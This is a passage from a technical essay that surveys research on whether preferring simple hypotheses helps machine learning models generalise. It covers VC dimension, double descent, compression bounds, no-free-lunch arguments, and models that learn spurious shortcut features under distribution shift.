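Daniel Herrmann, later a co-author of *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argued in 2020 that the theorem gives no reason to prefer simple hypotheses. The proof depends on how many hypotheses the algorithm considers, not on their length. Suppose it considers a million. A hypothesis with a true risk above 10% fits 160 examples with probability below $0.9^{160}$, so the probability that any such hypothesis among the million fits them all is below 5%. This bound is the same whether the algorithm considers the million shortest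 hypotheses in the class or the million longest. Herrmann therefore defined an "anti-Occam" algorithm that considers only the most complex hypotheses and needs no more examples than an Occam algorithm does.

Both algorithms need some candidate that fits the data. Herrmann argued that, since nobody knows the target in advance, even an Occam algorithm tacitly assumes that some hypothesis in the restricted set is similar enough to the target to fit the examples. If every restricted set contains such a hypothesis, the longest hypotheses will do as well as the shortest.

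Keinath-Esmail and Louis make two objections. First, there may be no most complex hypothesis, because a class can have infinitely many descriptions, and one can always pad a program with lines that do nothing. Second, and more importantly, an Occam algorithm does not need the similarity assumption. Its length limit is never below $\ell(f)$, so the target is always among its candidates. An anti-Occam algorithm's million long hypotheses may not include the target, in which case probably none of them will fit and the algorithm will return nothing.

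These objections show that the two algorithms are not equally useful, but Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept Herrmann's main conclusion. Any restriction works if it leaves few enough candidates and keeps the target among them. In their example, a learner who somehow knows that the target's code number comes from an obscure sequence of prime numbers could search only that sequence and do very well, whether or not the target was simple. Length is a convenient restriction for a learner without such knowledge, because there are few short hypotheses and the learner can start with the shortest and raise the limit until the target is included. They call this a pragmatic justification, and describe passages in the 1987 paper that appear to promise more as "decorative prose".

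Their distinction seems right. Starting with short hypotheses is a good way to search, but it does not make the target short. The guarantee also weakens as the target gets longer, because the learner has to search more hypotheses and needs more examples to rule out the wrong ones.

### Simple classes and simple hypotheses

Sterkenburg (2024) argues in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that classical machine learning theory justifies a kind of razor that applies to classes of hypotheses, not to single hypotheses. The relevant property of a class is its capacity, meaning how flexibly it can fit arbitrary labels.

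For tasks with two labels, the standard measure of capacity is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of inputs, in some arrangement, that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the straight lines that divide the mango square can produce all $2^3 = 8$ labellings of three mangoes that do not lie in a row. They cannot produce every labelling of four mangoes, however the mangoes are arranged. If the four are at the corners of a square, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The VC dimension of this class is therefore 3.

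A class can have low capacity even if every member is complicated. A class of 100 random tables of labels, written down in advance, has too few members to produce all $2^7 = 128$ labellings of seven inputs, so its VC dimension is at most 6. Conversely, the sine functions with a single adjustable weight are simple, but they can fit any list of labels, so their VC dimension is infinite.

The central theorem is that if a class of hypotheses has finite VC dimension, then with enough examples the training error of every hypothesis in the class is probably close to its true risk, whatever the source of the data. The hypothesis with the lowest training error is then probably nearly the best in the class. If the VC dimension is infinite, no method has such a guarantee. For a finite VC dimension $d$, the gap between training error and true risk shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d\,\log n / n}$, where $n$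 is the number of examples, so classes with lower capacity need fewer examples.

Sterkenburg calls the resulting case for simplicity a means-ends argument, in which anyone who wants a better guarantee should use a simpler class. This does not require the truth to be simple, but the guarantee is relative to the class. If the real border between good and bad mangoes is a circle, the best straight line might be wrong about 20% of them, and the theorem only guarantees a hypothesis nearly as accurate as that line. Prior knowledge has to limit how simple a class we choose, because a class that is too simple will contain no good hypothesis.

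### Random labels and double descent

Experiments with neural networks made this theory look much less relevant. In the best-known experiment, from 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained popular image networks on random labels, and the networks fitted them almost perfectly. When trained on the original labels, the same networks also fitted the training images closely and did well on new ones.

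A network trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels can have a training error near zero, but its true risk is 90% because there are ten classes. A guarantee based only on capacity must hold for every source of data, including one with random labels. If a class of networks can fit those labels, the guarantee must therefore allow a gap of about 90 points between training error and true risk, even when the labels are real.

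Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the part of a network's possible functions that training can reach is not simple either, since ordinary training also found solutions that fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues also switched off three common methods of discouraging overfitting, and the networks still did well on real labels, though slightly worse.

Noisy labels cause a further difficulty. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong at random, in both the training set and new data, so that even the best hypothesis has a true risk of 10%. A hypothesis that interpolates, or fits every training example exactly, has zero training error, so the gap between its true risk and its training error is at least 10 points however much data there is. No theorem in which this gap shrinks to zero as data grows can apply to it.

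Interpolation can still be harmless. A mango map could have a sensible straight border plus a tiny island around each mislabelled mango. The map fits every example, but new mangoes rarely land on the islands, so the islands cause few errors. In 2021, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin found a similar structure in some simple models, where the learned function was the sum of a smooth part that predicts well and a spiky part that fits the noise.

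Double descent is the other well-known departure from the classical picture, in which test error first falls as capacity increases, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. Belkin and colleagues showed in 2019 that the error can fall again as capacity increases past the point where the model fits every training example. Wilson traces reports of the effect back to at least 1989.

A linear model trained on 100 noisy examples shows how this happens. With fewer than 100 weights, the model generally cannot fit every example. With exactly 100, usually only one solution fits them all, and it may fluctuate sharply between examples. With 1,000 weights, infinitely many solutions fit, and a standard training method finds the one with the smallest weights, which is often much smoother. The second descent therefore depends on which solution training finds. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon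 in Deep Learning* (2024) likewise attributes the effect to well-chosen inductive biases, which are the tendencies that lead a learner to select one hypothesis over another.

The shape of the curve can also depend on how capacity is measured. Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that for several other kinds of model, the second descent disappears and the curve regains its classical shape when capacity is measured by the effective number of parameters. They did not examine deep networks.

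### The explanatory gap

After these results, many researchers began to explain generalisation by simplicity bias instead of low capacity. They disagree about whether "simple" means being smooth, having small weights, or having a short description.

Sterkenburg and colleagues argued in August 2026 that this account changes what "simplicity" means. In the classical theory, simplicity is a property of a class of functions, and a theorem connects it with generalisation. In the newer explanations, it is a property of a single function. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for that property, and they think using the same word makes this easy to miss. Calling a function with small weights "simple" makes a preference for it look like an application of Occam's razor, but the preference is a substantial assumption about which functions are good, and it depends on the choice of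 language.

They consider three ways to fill the gap. The first is to suppose that the world is simple, which they find too strong and too general to explain much. The second is to suppose that the ways people collect and organise data tend to produce data sets with simple patterns. The third is to look for assumptions that hold in particular fields. For example, Batterman and Woodward argued in 2025 that natural images have characteristic statistical regularities, and that networks succeed with images because they are good at finding these regularities. This third approach does not provide a general principle, because what works for images may not work for tables of numbers.

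The claim that no theorem concerns single functions is too strong if taken literally, because the description-length bound gives each hypothesis its own guarantee. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply in a footnote that such bounds are tight only when the hypotheses that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen code. They consider this an assumption about the learning problem, so the disagreement is about that assumption.

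### Compression bounds and soft biases

The strongest replies were already in print when Sterkenburg and colleagues wrote. Wilson argues that interpolation and double descent never required a new theory, because bounds like the description-length bound depend on the function a network learned, not on how many functions it could express.

A hypothesis that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes needs about 166,000 bits, which puts the bound on its error above 100%. A hypothesis learned from real labels may be far shorter, and the bound may then be informative. Dziugaite and Roy found this contrast in 2017 with a related type of bound, which was informative for networks trained on real labels of handwritten digits but not for networks trained on random ones. Zhang and colleagues had asked for a measure that distinguishes these two cases, as this bound does.

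Wilson recommends a soft inductive bias, which keeps every hypothesis available but prefers some to others. His example is a polynomial of very high degree, with a penalty that weighs more heavily on the coefficients of higher powers of $x$. Suppose the penalty is $\sum_j 2^j w_j^2$, where $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$, and the data are the points $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$. The line $y = x$ has a penalty of 2, while the parabola $y = 1 + x - x^2$ also passes through both points but has a penalty of 7. If terms up to $x^2$ are available, the line has the lowest penalty of all the curves that fit. With more terms and enough weight on fitting the data, the model can also fit pure noise. In Wilson's demonstrations, a 150-degree polynomial fitted noise perfectly but gave reasonable curves for structured data. So neural networks are not the only models that can fit noise perfectly and still generalise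 well on structured data.

For real networks, researchers can replace $C(h)$ with the size of the compressed file. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues, who proved with 95% confidence that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. To get a bound that low from the formula above with 50,000 examples, the description could be at most about 4,000 bits long, even with no training errors. Researchers therefore have to compress the network drastically, and strictly speaking the bound applies to the compressed version. Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that newer bounds for language models do not depend on this kind of compression.

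Larger networks can also have better generalisation bounds, because after training they sometimes compress to a smaller size than small networks do. This would help explain the second descent, in which test error falls as weights are added.

The bound assumes only that the examples are independent and come from one source, and that nobody tailored the code to the training labels. The code does not have to reflect any truth about the world, since a badly chosen one only makes the bound loose. Researchers also do not have to assume that a particular trained network is compressible, because they can test this by compressing it.

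If a network fits its training data and compresses well, that is a provable reason to expect it to generalise, which answers part of the criticism by Sterkenburg and colleagues. An ordinary test set gives a better guarantee, with a margin of 1.2 points from 10,000 examples. Compression is useful because it helps explain why the network generalises, but it does not explain why a compressible network could fit the labels of real photographs in the first place.

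### No free lunch

A learner needs some assumption about the data to generalise better than chance. In the example with 16 possible inputs and ten known labels, 64 hypotheses fit the known labels. For each of the six remaining inputs, 32 hypotheses give one label and 32 give the other. If all 64 are equally likely to be true, any prediction is right half the time on average, so a learner that picks the simplest hypothesis does no better than one that picks the most complex. This is a small case of David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem, by which every learner has the same accuracy on unseen inputs, averaged over all possible labellings of the inputs.

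Goldblum and colleagues reply that real problems are not a random draw from all possible labellings. Nearly all possible labellings are incompressible, and they prove a version of the no free lunch theorem in which learning fails because of this incompressibility. If the labels are random, then with enough data no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing, even on the data it was fitted to, because a classifier that did better would provide a way to compress the labels.

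They then show that trained networks can compress real labels. For CIFAR-10 and most of the tabular datasets they tried, the encoding took fewer bits than a list of the labels, even counting the compressed network.

In their most surprising test, Goldblum and colleagues applied convolutional networks, which exploit the arrangement of pixels in a picture, to tables on subjects such as airline delays. They turned each row into an image, with one pixel for each column. The arrangement of the pixels meant nothing, so the networks' design for images should not have helped. The networks still performed well, and error bounds based on their compressed size came close to their actual test error. This suggests that much of the success of convolutional networks comes from a general preference for short descriptions, and not only from a match between the networks and images.

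The result supports the assumption that the labels people want to predict usually have short descriptions, but it does not explain why they do. People also chose to collect these data sets, often because they expected to find a pattern, so the data sets are not a fair sample of all the questions one could ask. Keinath-Esmail and Louis likewise leave open why the data that people care about are so simple.

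### A theorem for data from short programs

If we assume that a short program produced the labels, it becomes possible to prove that the shortest network generalises. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, do this for a small programming language with variables, loops, if-statements and simple arithmetic. Their proof has four steps:

1. They show how to turn any program $P$ in this language into a ReLU network that gives the same answers. A loop becomes the same block of layers repeated many times, so the network can be very deep and still have a short description.
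2. If the program has $L$ lines and $V$ variables, and no number in it exceeds $B$, the network's description has a length of at most about $s = L^3V^2\ln B$, leaving out a constant.
3. The shortest network that fits the data cannot be longer than this one. Both therefore belong to the set of networks with length at most $s$, and the size of that set grows exponentially with $s$.
4. Two networks that disagree on at least a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs give the same answers on all $n$ examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With enough examples, it is unlikely that any such pair in the set agrees on all of them. The shortest network therefore agrees with the program on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of new inputs.

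The number of examples required is about $(L^3V^2\ln B + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$, again leaving out a constant.

One example is recognising prime numbers with a network that was not designed to test for them. If the training data are $n$ random numbers from 1 to $N$, labelled as prime or not, the error of the shortest network that fits them is at most proportional to $(\ln N)/n$. About one number in $\ln N$ is prime, so a network that always answers "not prime" also has a low error. The theorem is informative when $n$ is much larger than $(\ln N)^2$, because the error is then much smaller than the share of primes.

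This theorem seemed to be missing because it concerns the shortest individual network. But its guarantee still comes from counting all the networks below a certain length, as in Blumer and colleagues' proof. It also assumes that a short program generated the labels and, in the main version, that every label is correct. Chatterjee and Sudijono extend it to data with a share $\rho$ of corrupted labels. The shortest network that fits these data, including the corrupted labels, has an error of at most a constant multiple of $\rho$ plus a term that shrinks as $1/n$.

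The theorem also assumes that the learner has found the shortest network that fits. Ordinary training isn't guaranteed to find it, even if it tends towards simple functions. The number of examples required can also be very large. For a program with 10 lines, 5 variables and values up to a million, $L^3V^2\ln B$ is about 345,000. Even if the missing constant were 1, an error of 10% would take about 3.5 million examples. The theorem explains how simple data can make generalisation possible, but it does not predict how many examples a real network needs.

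### Bennett's weakness criterion

Bennett (2024) argues in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* that length is the wrong criterion for judging hypotheses. Bennett proposes choosing the least constraining hypothesis among those that have given the right answers so far, so that an explanation is no more specific than necessary.

In Bennett's framework, a vocabulary is a set of basic facts, and a statement is a set of these facts that can be true together. A task consists of incomplete descriptions of situations and the correct ways to complete them. A policy is a statement that restricts how to complete them. Its description length is the number of facts it contains, and its weakness is the number of statements that include it, so a weaker policy is compatible with more statements. Suppose one policy has one fact and a weakness of 10, another has three facts and a weakness of 50, and both allow exactly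 the right answers on the examples. The first policy is shorter but the second is weaker, so choosing the shortest policy gives a different result from choosing the weakest.

Bennett also proves that length becomes meaningless if the vocabulary contains every possible fact. Any combination of facts is then a single fact with its own name, so every policy has an equivalent of length 1, though policies still differ in weakness. Bennett cites earlier proofs that choosing the weakest policy maximises the probability of generalising, and experiments in which weak policies generalised 110% to 500% better than short ones.

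Bennett's proofs assume that every task in the vocabulary is equally likely, on the grounds that the environment has no goals of its own and a uniform distribution expresses this impartiality. However, what "equally likely" means depends on how the tasks are listed. If we replace one word for grass with separate words for long and short grass, more tasks involve grass, so their total probability can rise even though the environment hasn't changed. Weakness counts statements in the vocabulary, so it also depends on the choice of language, which is Bennett's objection to description length.

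The assumption that tasks are drawn uniformly is also unrealistic, because people and animals face some tasks far more often than others. If the stricter policy is correct and the weaker one is not for 99% of a farmer's tasks, the stricter policy will generalise more often, however many other tasks the vocabulary could express. Goldblum and colleagues' evidence from real data concerns labels rather than Bennett's tasks, but it also gives a reason to doubt that tasks are drawn uniformly.

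In ordinary classification, weakness may not distinguish between hypotheses. Each hypothesis gives one label to each input, so with 16 possible inputs it allows exactly 16 input-label pairs. If we measure weakness by counting these pairs, all 64 hypotheses that fit the ten examples are equally weak. The criterion is more useful where a policy can allow several answers to the same input.

Bennett's account of why short hypotheses so often generalise is more persuasive than the claim that weakness is always best. When vocabulary is limited, it is efficient to give short names to widely useful constraints, and natural selection or other goal-directed processes would favour vocabularies that do. Shortness would then correlate with generalisation because both are connected with usefulness, without either causing the other. On this view, if a hypothesis is short in a language shaped by past tasks,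 that is some evidence that it will work on new tasks that resemble them.

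## When the simplest accurate hypothesis uses a spurious feature

The guarantees for short hypotheses cover only new examples from the same source as the training data. When the source changes, preferring short hypotheses can do harm, because the shortest accurate one may use a feature that predicted the label only in the old source. The 20-bit background rule for sorting cows from camels is an invented example, but real networks can learn such hypotheses even when better features are available.

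### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data sets in which each feature has a precisely defined simplicity. They measure it by the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes as well as possible using that feature alone. With a linear feature, one class has negative values and the other has positive values, so one piece is enough. With a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate across five bands of values, so the boundary needs four pieces.

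Shah and colleagues trained several kinds of network on a data set with one linear feature and 49 that were 5-slabs, where each feature predicted the label perfectly by itself. They then shuffled some of the features to find out which ones the networks used. Shuffling the linear feature reduced accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 slabs together changed none of the networks' answers and hardly affected their confidence. The result was the same with 249 slabs. When the linear feature was absent, the networks reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples, so they were able to learn the slabs.

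Image networks behaved the same way. Each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four standard networks used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

In these data sets, the simple feature was at least as accurate as the others, so relying on it did no harm until the source changed. In another data set, the linear feature was right only 95% of the time, while each of the 7-slab features was always right. The networks still relied entirely on the linear feature and scored between 94% and 95% on new examples from the same source. They got 98.4% to 99.9% of the training examples right, so they had memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning the slabs. Neither averaging the answers of several networks nor training on examples altered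 to cause mistakes solved the problem.

These data sets are extreme, since features in real data seldom differ so neatly in simplicity. The experiments also do not show how much better a complex feature has to be, or how much data a network needs, before the network switches to the complex one.

### How much data outweighs a shorter rule

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, which Tom Marty and colleagues published in March 2026, predicts when the switch should happen. It treats training as a search for the model $p$ that minimises

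$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p).$$

Here $L(p)$ is the length of the model in bits and $N$ is the number of training examples. $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that the model needs, compared with a model that knows the true probabilities. The first term is a fixed cost, while the second grows with every example. A longer but more accurate model $p_2$ therefore overtakes a shorter model $p_1$ once the number of examples exceeds

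$$N^* = \frac{L(p_2) - L(p_1)}{D(p_1) - D(p_2)}.$$

In the animal-picture example, the background rule takes 20 bits to describe and is 95% accurate, while the shape rule takes 200 bits and is 99% accurate. Suppose each rule gives its answer a probability equal to its accuracy. Encoding a label with the background rule then takes $-\log_2 0.95$, or 0.074 bits, when the rule is right and 4.32 bits when it is wrong, for an average of 0.286 bits. The shape rule averages 0.081 bits. It is 180 bits longer but needs about 0.206 fewer bits per label, so its total is lower after about 876 pictures, which agrees with the earlier totals for 500 and 1,000 pictures.

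The number of examples needed depends strongly on how reliable the background is. If the background matched the animal 98% of the time instead of 95%, the shape rule would save only 0.061 bits per example, and the switch to it would come only after about 3,000 examples. At 99%, the shape rule would save nothing, and the shorter background rule would be preferred however much data there was.

The formula also plausibly explains the results of Shah and colleagues. When the linear feature is perfect, the slabs save no bits, so there is no reason to use them. In the data set where it is 95% accurate, a tenth of the examples lie in a range where it carries no information about the label. A perfect slab saves one bit on each of these, or 0.1 bits per example on average. Without the linear feature, the slab would save one bit on every example. Justifying the slab may therefore take about ten times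 as many examples when the linear feature is present, which would explain why the networks did not use the slabs even when there was enough data to learn them.

### A range of data sizes that favours the robust rule

More data does not always favour the rule people want. Marty and colleagues suppose that the training source is a mixture of environments, such as different farms, in which some features have different links with the label. They compare three kinds of model:

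- The spurious model uses a simple feature whose link with the label varies between environments, and relies on the average link.
- The robust model uses only features whose link with the label is the same everywhere, such as an animal's shape.
- The Bayes-optimal model uses everything in the input, including clues about which environment the example came from.

If $e$ stands for the environment, the Bayes-optimal model predicts the label with

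$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_e p(y \mid x, e)\, p(e \mid x).$$

A model that recognises which environment each input comes from predicts the training source at least as well as any other model, but it can fail in a new environment. It often also has the longest description, because recognising environments can require a lot of memorised detail.

Suppose every animal picture carries the serial number of the camera that took it, and each of 100 cameras nearly always photographs one kind of animal. A third rule combines the animal's shape with a list of the cameras. Each entry takes 20 bits, 19 for the serial number and one for the animal, so the list adds 2,000 bits.

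| Rule | Length in bits | Accuracy | Average bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 20 | 95% | 0.286 |
| Shape | 200 | 99% | 0.081 |
| Shape and camera | 2,200 | 99.9% | 0.011 |

The camera rule saves about 0.07 bits per example compared with the shape rule, so its total becomes the shorter of the two after about 29,000 examples. The shape rule has the shortest total of all three only between 876 and 29,000 examples. With less data the background rule has the shortest total, and with more the camera rule does, although it will fail when someone moves the cameras.

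This range can also be empty. If there were only two cameras, the list would add 40 bits instead of 2,000. The shape rule would then never have the shortest total, so the learner would switch directly from the background rule to the camera rule at about 800 examples.

Raising the generalisation threshold τ does not help either, because requiring very high test accuracy can exclude the robust rule. With τ at 99.5%, only the camera rule passes. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove a related result in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, showing that for a type of regression, using a spurious feature can lower the error on new data from the same source.

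### Coloured digits with watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested their predictions on handwritten digits, which the network has to classify as below 5 or at least 5. Each digit is red or green, and the link between colour and label is reversed between the two environments. Some versions add a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels at the edge of the picture. Each environment has its own watermark patterns, so a network that memorises them can identify the environment and then predict the label from the colour.

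Their two main experiments correspond to the two ends of the range:

| | Spurious against robust | Robust against Bayes-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from colour alone | 75% | 50% |
| Accuracy from the digit's shape | 100% | 85% |
| Watermark patterns to memorise | None | 100 |
| Predicted switch as data increase | From colour to shape | From shape to watermark and colour |

To predict when each switch would happen, they measured the length and accuracy of a model for each feature. They trained these models on data in which they had shuffled all the other features, and measured length by prequential coding. They then trained new networks on unshuffled training sets of many sizes and used permutation importance to find which feature each network relied on most.

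The networks switched in the predicted order and at close to the predicted sizes. Making the colour less reliable made the first switch happen earlier, and adding watermark patterns delayed the second. Across all versions of the task, the predicted and observed sizes correlated at 0.976. The main discrepancy was that the networks changed gradually, using a mixture of features near each switch, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change. Marty and colleagues attribute this to their assumption that each candidate model uses a separate set of features.

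A correlation of 0.976 strongly supports the theory, but only in a narrow setting. All the networks had the same two hidden layers of 256 units, and the pictures were only 32 pixels wide, because prequential coding requires retraining a network many times. Since prequential length reflects how quickly a network learns, the experiments show that how quickly it learns each feature separately predicts which one it will use when they occur together. They do not show that networks minimise length in a language chosen independently of the networks.

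A rule's description length depends on what a network has already learned, so earlier training can change how many examples are needed before the shape rule is preferred to the background rule. Suppose a network has already learned enough about animal outlines that the shape rule takes only 60 bits to describe. The shape rule is then 40 bits longer than the background rule instead of 180, and gives a shorter total description after about 195 examples instead of 876.

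Marty and colleagues also suggest that limiting the training data can act as regularisation, since it keeps the learner from using complex clues about the environment. This is correct in their framework but hard to apply, because a developer would need to know where the favourable range of data amounts ends, and ordinary test accuracy keeps rising beyond that point.

### A shorter rule that fits every training example

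In these examples the shortcut was usually less accurate than the intended rule, so enough data could reveal the difference. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give a formal definition for cases in which the training data reveal no difference at all. Let $f^*$ be the intended rule and $X$ the set of training inputs. A shortcut is a rule $r$ such that

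$$r(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in X, \qquad C(r) < C(f^*).$$

If a rule that uses a spurious feature fits the data and is shorter than the intended rule, a learner that returns the shortest rule consistent with the data cannot return the intended one. More data help only if they include an input on which the two rules differ.

One example is the task of recognising strings that consist of some zeros followed by the same number of ones. The training data are all 31 binary strings of at most four symbols. Only 01 and 0011 have the right form, so a rule that accepts exactly these two strings makes no mistakes on the training data. This rule can be shorter than one that counts the zeros and ones and compares the totals, but it rejects 000111 and every longer string of the right form.

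Longer training strings would eventually make the list longer than the general rule. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, study how long the strings have to be. They assume that the learner sees every string up to some length with its correct label, has unlimited computing power and returns the simplest rule that fits. They prove that no other method can guarantee success on all longer strings from shorter training strings than this learner needs.

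A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. If the correct automaton has $c$ states, training on all strings of up to $2c-2$ symbols is enough to rule out every wrong automaton that is at least as simple, because each one gives a different answer from the correct automaton on at least one of those strings. Checking whether a string has an even number of ones takes two states, so strings of at most two symbols are enough.

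No finite automaton can recognise the strings with equal numbers of zeros and ones for every length, but a context-free grammar, a more powerful kind of rule, can. With context-free grammars, the simplest rule will eventually be the right one as the length increases, but Chen and colleagues prove that no computable formula gives a sufficient length from the size of the grammar.

Yang and colleagues studied the problem in small language models that evaluate nested expressions, such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. One model used chain of thought, writing every step into a single growing text. The other, a recursive model, opened a separate text for each subproblem and passed only the answer back. The chain-of-thought model had access to more information, including details irrelevant to the current step.

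Yang and colleagues prove that this extra information can be harmful. Suppose the shortest rule that uses only the relevant text is longer than the rule the full-text model has learned. Then the full-text model answers at least one subproblem correctly within a training example but incorrectly when that subproblem appears alone. The proof is by contradiction. If the learned rule always gave the same answer with and without the surrounding text, it would need only the relevant text, and it would be shorter than the shortest such rule.

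Both models answered at least 99.6% of new calculations correctly when these were up to the maximum training length. On calculations 1.25 to 1.5 times that length, the recursive model got 99.3% right and the full-text model got 24.5%. To find out why, Yang and colleagues planted signals that matched the answer in training but not in later tests. In one version, a number from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer in training. The full-text model was right every time on new examples from the training source. When the number no longer equalled the answer, the model was right only 7.0% of the time and output the planted number in 92.7% of cases. The recursive model, which had no access to the number, was right 87.3% of the time.

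The pattern held for all six signals the researchers tried. After the change, the full-text model's accuracy was between 0.3% and 14.7%, and the recursive model's was between 86.0% and 99.7%. This is good evidence that the full-text models had learned the planted shortcuts. The evidence that the models learned these shortcuts because they were shorter is less direct, since the researchers did not measure the lengths of the learned rules. Restricting the text worked because the researchers knew which parts were irrelevant.

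### When the true rule is also the simplest

A preference for simplicity can also help under distribution shift. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, trained an image generator on circles that varied in background shade, colour and size. Each feature had two options, and the generator saw only four of the eight combinations. It still produced correct pictures of the other four.

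Ge and colleagues then studied a simpler version of the task, in which a small network has to return three input numbers unchanged. The training inputs were clustered around four corners of a cube, (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (0,1,0) and (1,0,0), and the trained network also returned inputs near the other four corners correctly. For comparison, they trained other networks to give correct answers near the first four corners and altered answers near the rest. Those networks had larger weights, which Ge and colleagues interpret as greater complexity.

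Their theorem assumes that the correct answer for a given input is the same in the old and new sources, and that the true model is the simplest of those that fit the old source as well as possible. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty for complexity, such as the sum of the squared weights. If every other model that fits is more complex than the true one by at least a gap $\Delta$, the bound on the extra loss on the new source shrinks roughly as $1/n$ with $n$ training examples. One part of the bound is proportional to $1/\Delta^2$. A second theorem allows the gap to shrink to zero if models that are nearly as simple as the true one also have nearly the same weights, but the guaranteed rate is then slower. Both theorems need further technical conditions on the shape of the loss.

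The crucial assumption is that the true model is the simplest. This is reasonable for the three numbers, because the four training corners do not lie in one plane, so the only linear formula that fits all four is the one that returns the input unchanged. Any other function that fits must be nonlinear. But in a collection where cows always stand on grass and camels on sand, a rule based on the background fits perfectly and is shorter than one based on the animal's shape. The assumption is then false, and the same penalty will lead the learner to the background rule.

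In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) prove a theorem that does not assume the true rule is the simplest. They call a hypothesis sparse if it depends on few features. In one of their examples, a network learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. The hypothesis "answer correctly if the pixel is red and wrongly if it is yellow" fits the training data perfectly, but a preference for sparse hypotheses rules it out because it uses the pixel as well as the animal.

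Aaronson and colleagues apply the same idea to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Call a thing "grue" if it is green until the start of 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue, but predicting colour from "grue" requires the date as well as the kind of stone. Goodman replied that for people whose basic words were "grue" and its opposite "bleen", "green" would require a date. Aaronson and colleagues answer by assuming that experience already comes divided into particular features, so their razor depends on those features, much as description length depends on the programming language.

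Their theorem assumes that the true rule and the learned rule each use at most $k$ of the available features. With enough training examples, every such learned rule that fits them will also be accurate on a new source, provided that the features used by either rule have the same joint distribution there. The other features can change in any way. The guarantee doesn't cover the animal pictures. The true rule uses the outline and the background rule uses the ground, so cows would have to appear on grass as often as before. Each rule uses one feature, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer the outline.

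Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the value of sparsity by predicting from census data whether people earn more than $50,000. They trained a simple model on people in California, with a penalty that controlled how many of 711 columns it used, and tested it on people in Texas. They scored the model by averaging its accuracy on the two income groups.

| Average number of columns used | New people in California | People in Texas |
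|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The models with 102 and 702 columns scored almost the same in California, but their scores differed by more than nine points in Texas. The sparsest model, with eight columns, was not the best because it left out useful information. Aaronson and colleagues call the result an association between sparsity and accuracy because they could not check whether the conditions of their theorem held.

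### Chance patterns and real regularities

Another argument for simplicity is based on imitation. In *Learning from Teaching Regularization*, Jin, Che and colleagues (2024) hypothesise that correlations that generalise are easier for another network to imitate than spurious ones. They trained one teacher network on the whole training set of CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, and another on only 2,560 of the pictures. The second teacher overfitted, and its test accuracy was 14 percentage points lower. Student networks then learned to copy the teachers' predictions. After the same amount of training, the first teacher's students matched their teacher more closely than the second teacher's students did, on both training and test pictures.

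Jin and colleagues turned this into a training method that penalises a network if its students have trouble copying it. On CIFAR-100, the method raised accuracy by up to 1.99 percentage points. The two-teacher experiment supports the hypothesis for overfitting, but neither teacher was designed to use a shortcut such as the background. A student could probably copy the 20-bit background rule more easily than the 200-bit shape rule, in which case the penalty would favour the shortcut.

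Much of the apparent conflict between the hypothesis and the experiments on shortcuts comes from different uses of the word "spurious". Jin and colleagues use it for correlations that arise from sampling noise. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) uses it similarly, for the strong correlations that can appear between unrelated variables in a sample when there are very many variables. In the work on shortcuts, a spurious correlation is a real regularity of the training source that fails elsewhere. The definition in *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the subject, covers both coincidences and correlations that an outside variable produces.

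Preferring simple hypotheses is a good defence against coincidences. Suppose a table records 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no details about each of ten animal pictures, each as random as a coin toss. Each detail has a 1/1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, so on average about one will seem to predict the animal perfectly. But specifying one detail out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, as many as listing the ten labels, so the apparent pattern achieves no compression. More data also removes the problem. With 100 pictures, the chance that any detail matches every label is less than one in $10^{27}$.

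Neither defence works against the link between cows and grass. The background rule takes 20 bits to describe and saves hundreds of bits on a large collection, so it does compress the labels. More pictures from the same source favour the shape rule only if it is more accurate there than the background rule.

The disagreement is therefore partly about wording, but it is still an empirical question how often the simplest rule that fits the data is the one people want. The answer probably depends on how they collected the data. In the circle experiment, the researchers chose training classes so that no rule simpler than the intended one would fit. Photographers find cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so their photos unintentionally allow a simpler rule, which is to classify the animal by its background.

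Labels from the new source can correct a learner that starts with the wrong rule. *From SLT to AIT*, a post by the AI research company Goodfire, gives a bound for a learner that assigns probabilities to many programs and updates them after every label. If one of the programs predicts the labels well throughout, the learner's total prediction error exceeds that program's by at most about the program's length in bits, even if the examples come from more than one source.

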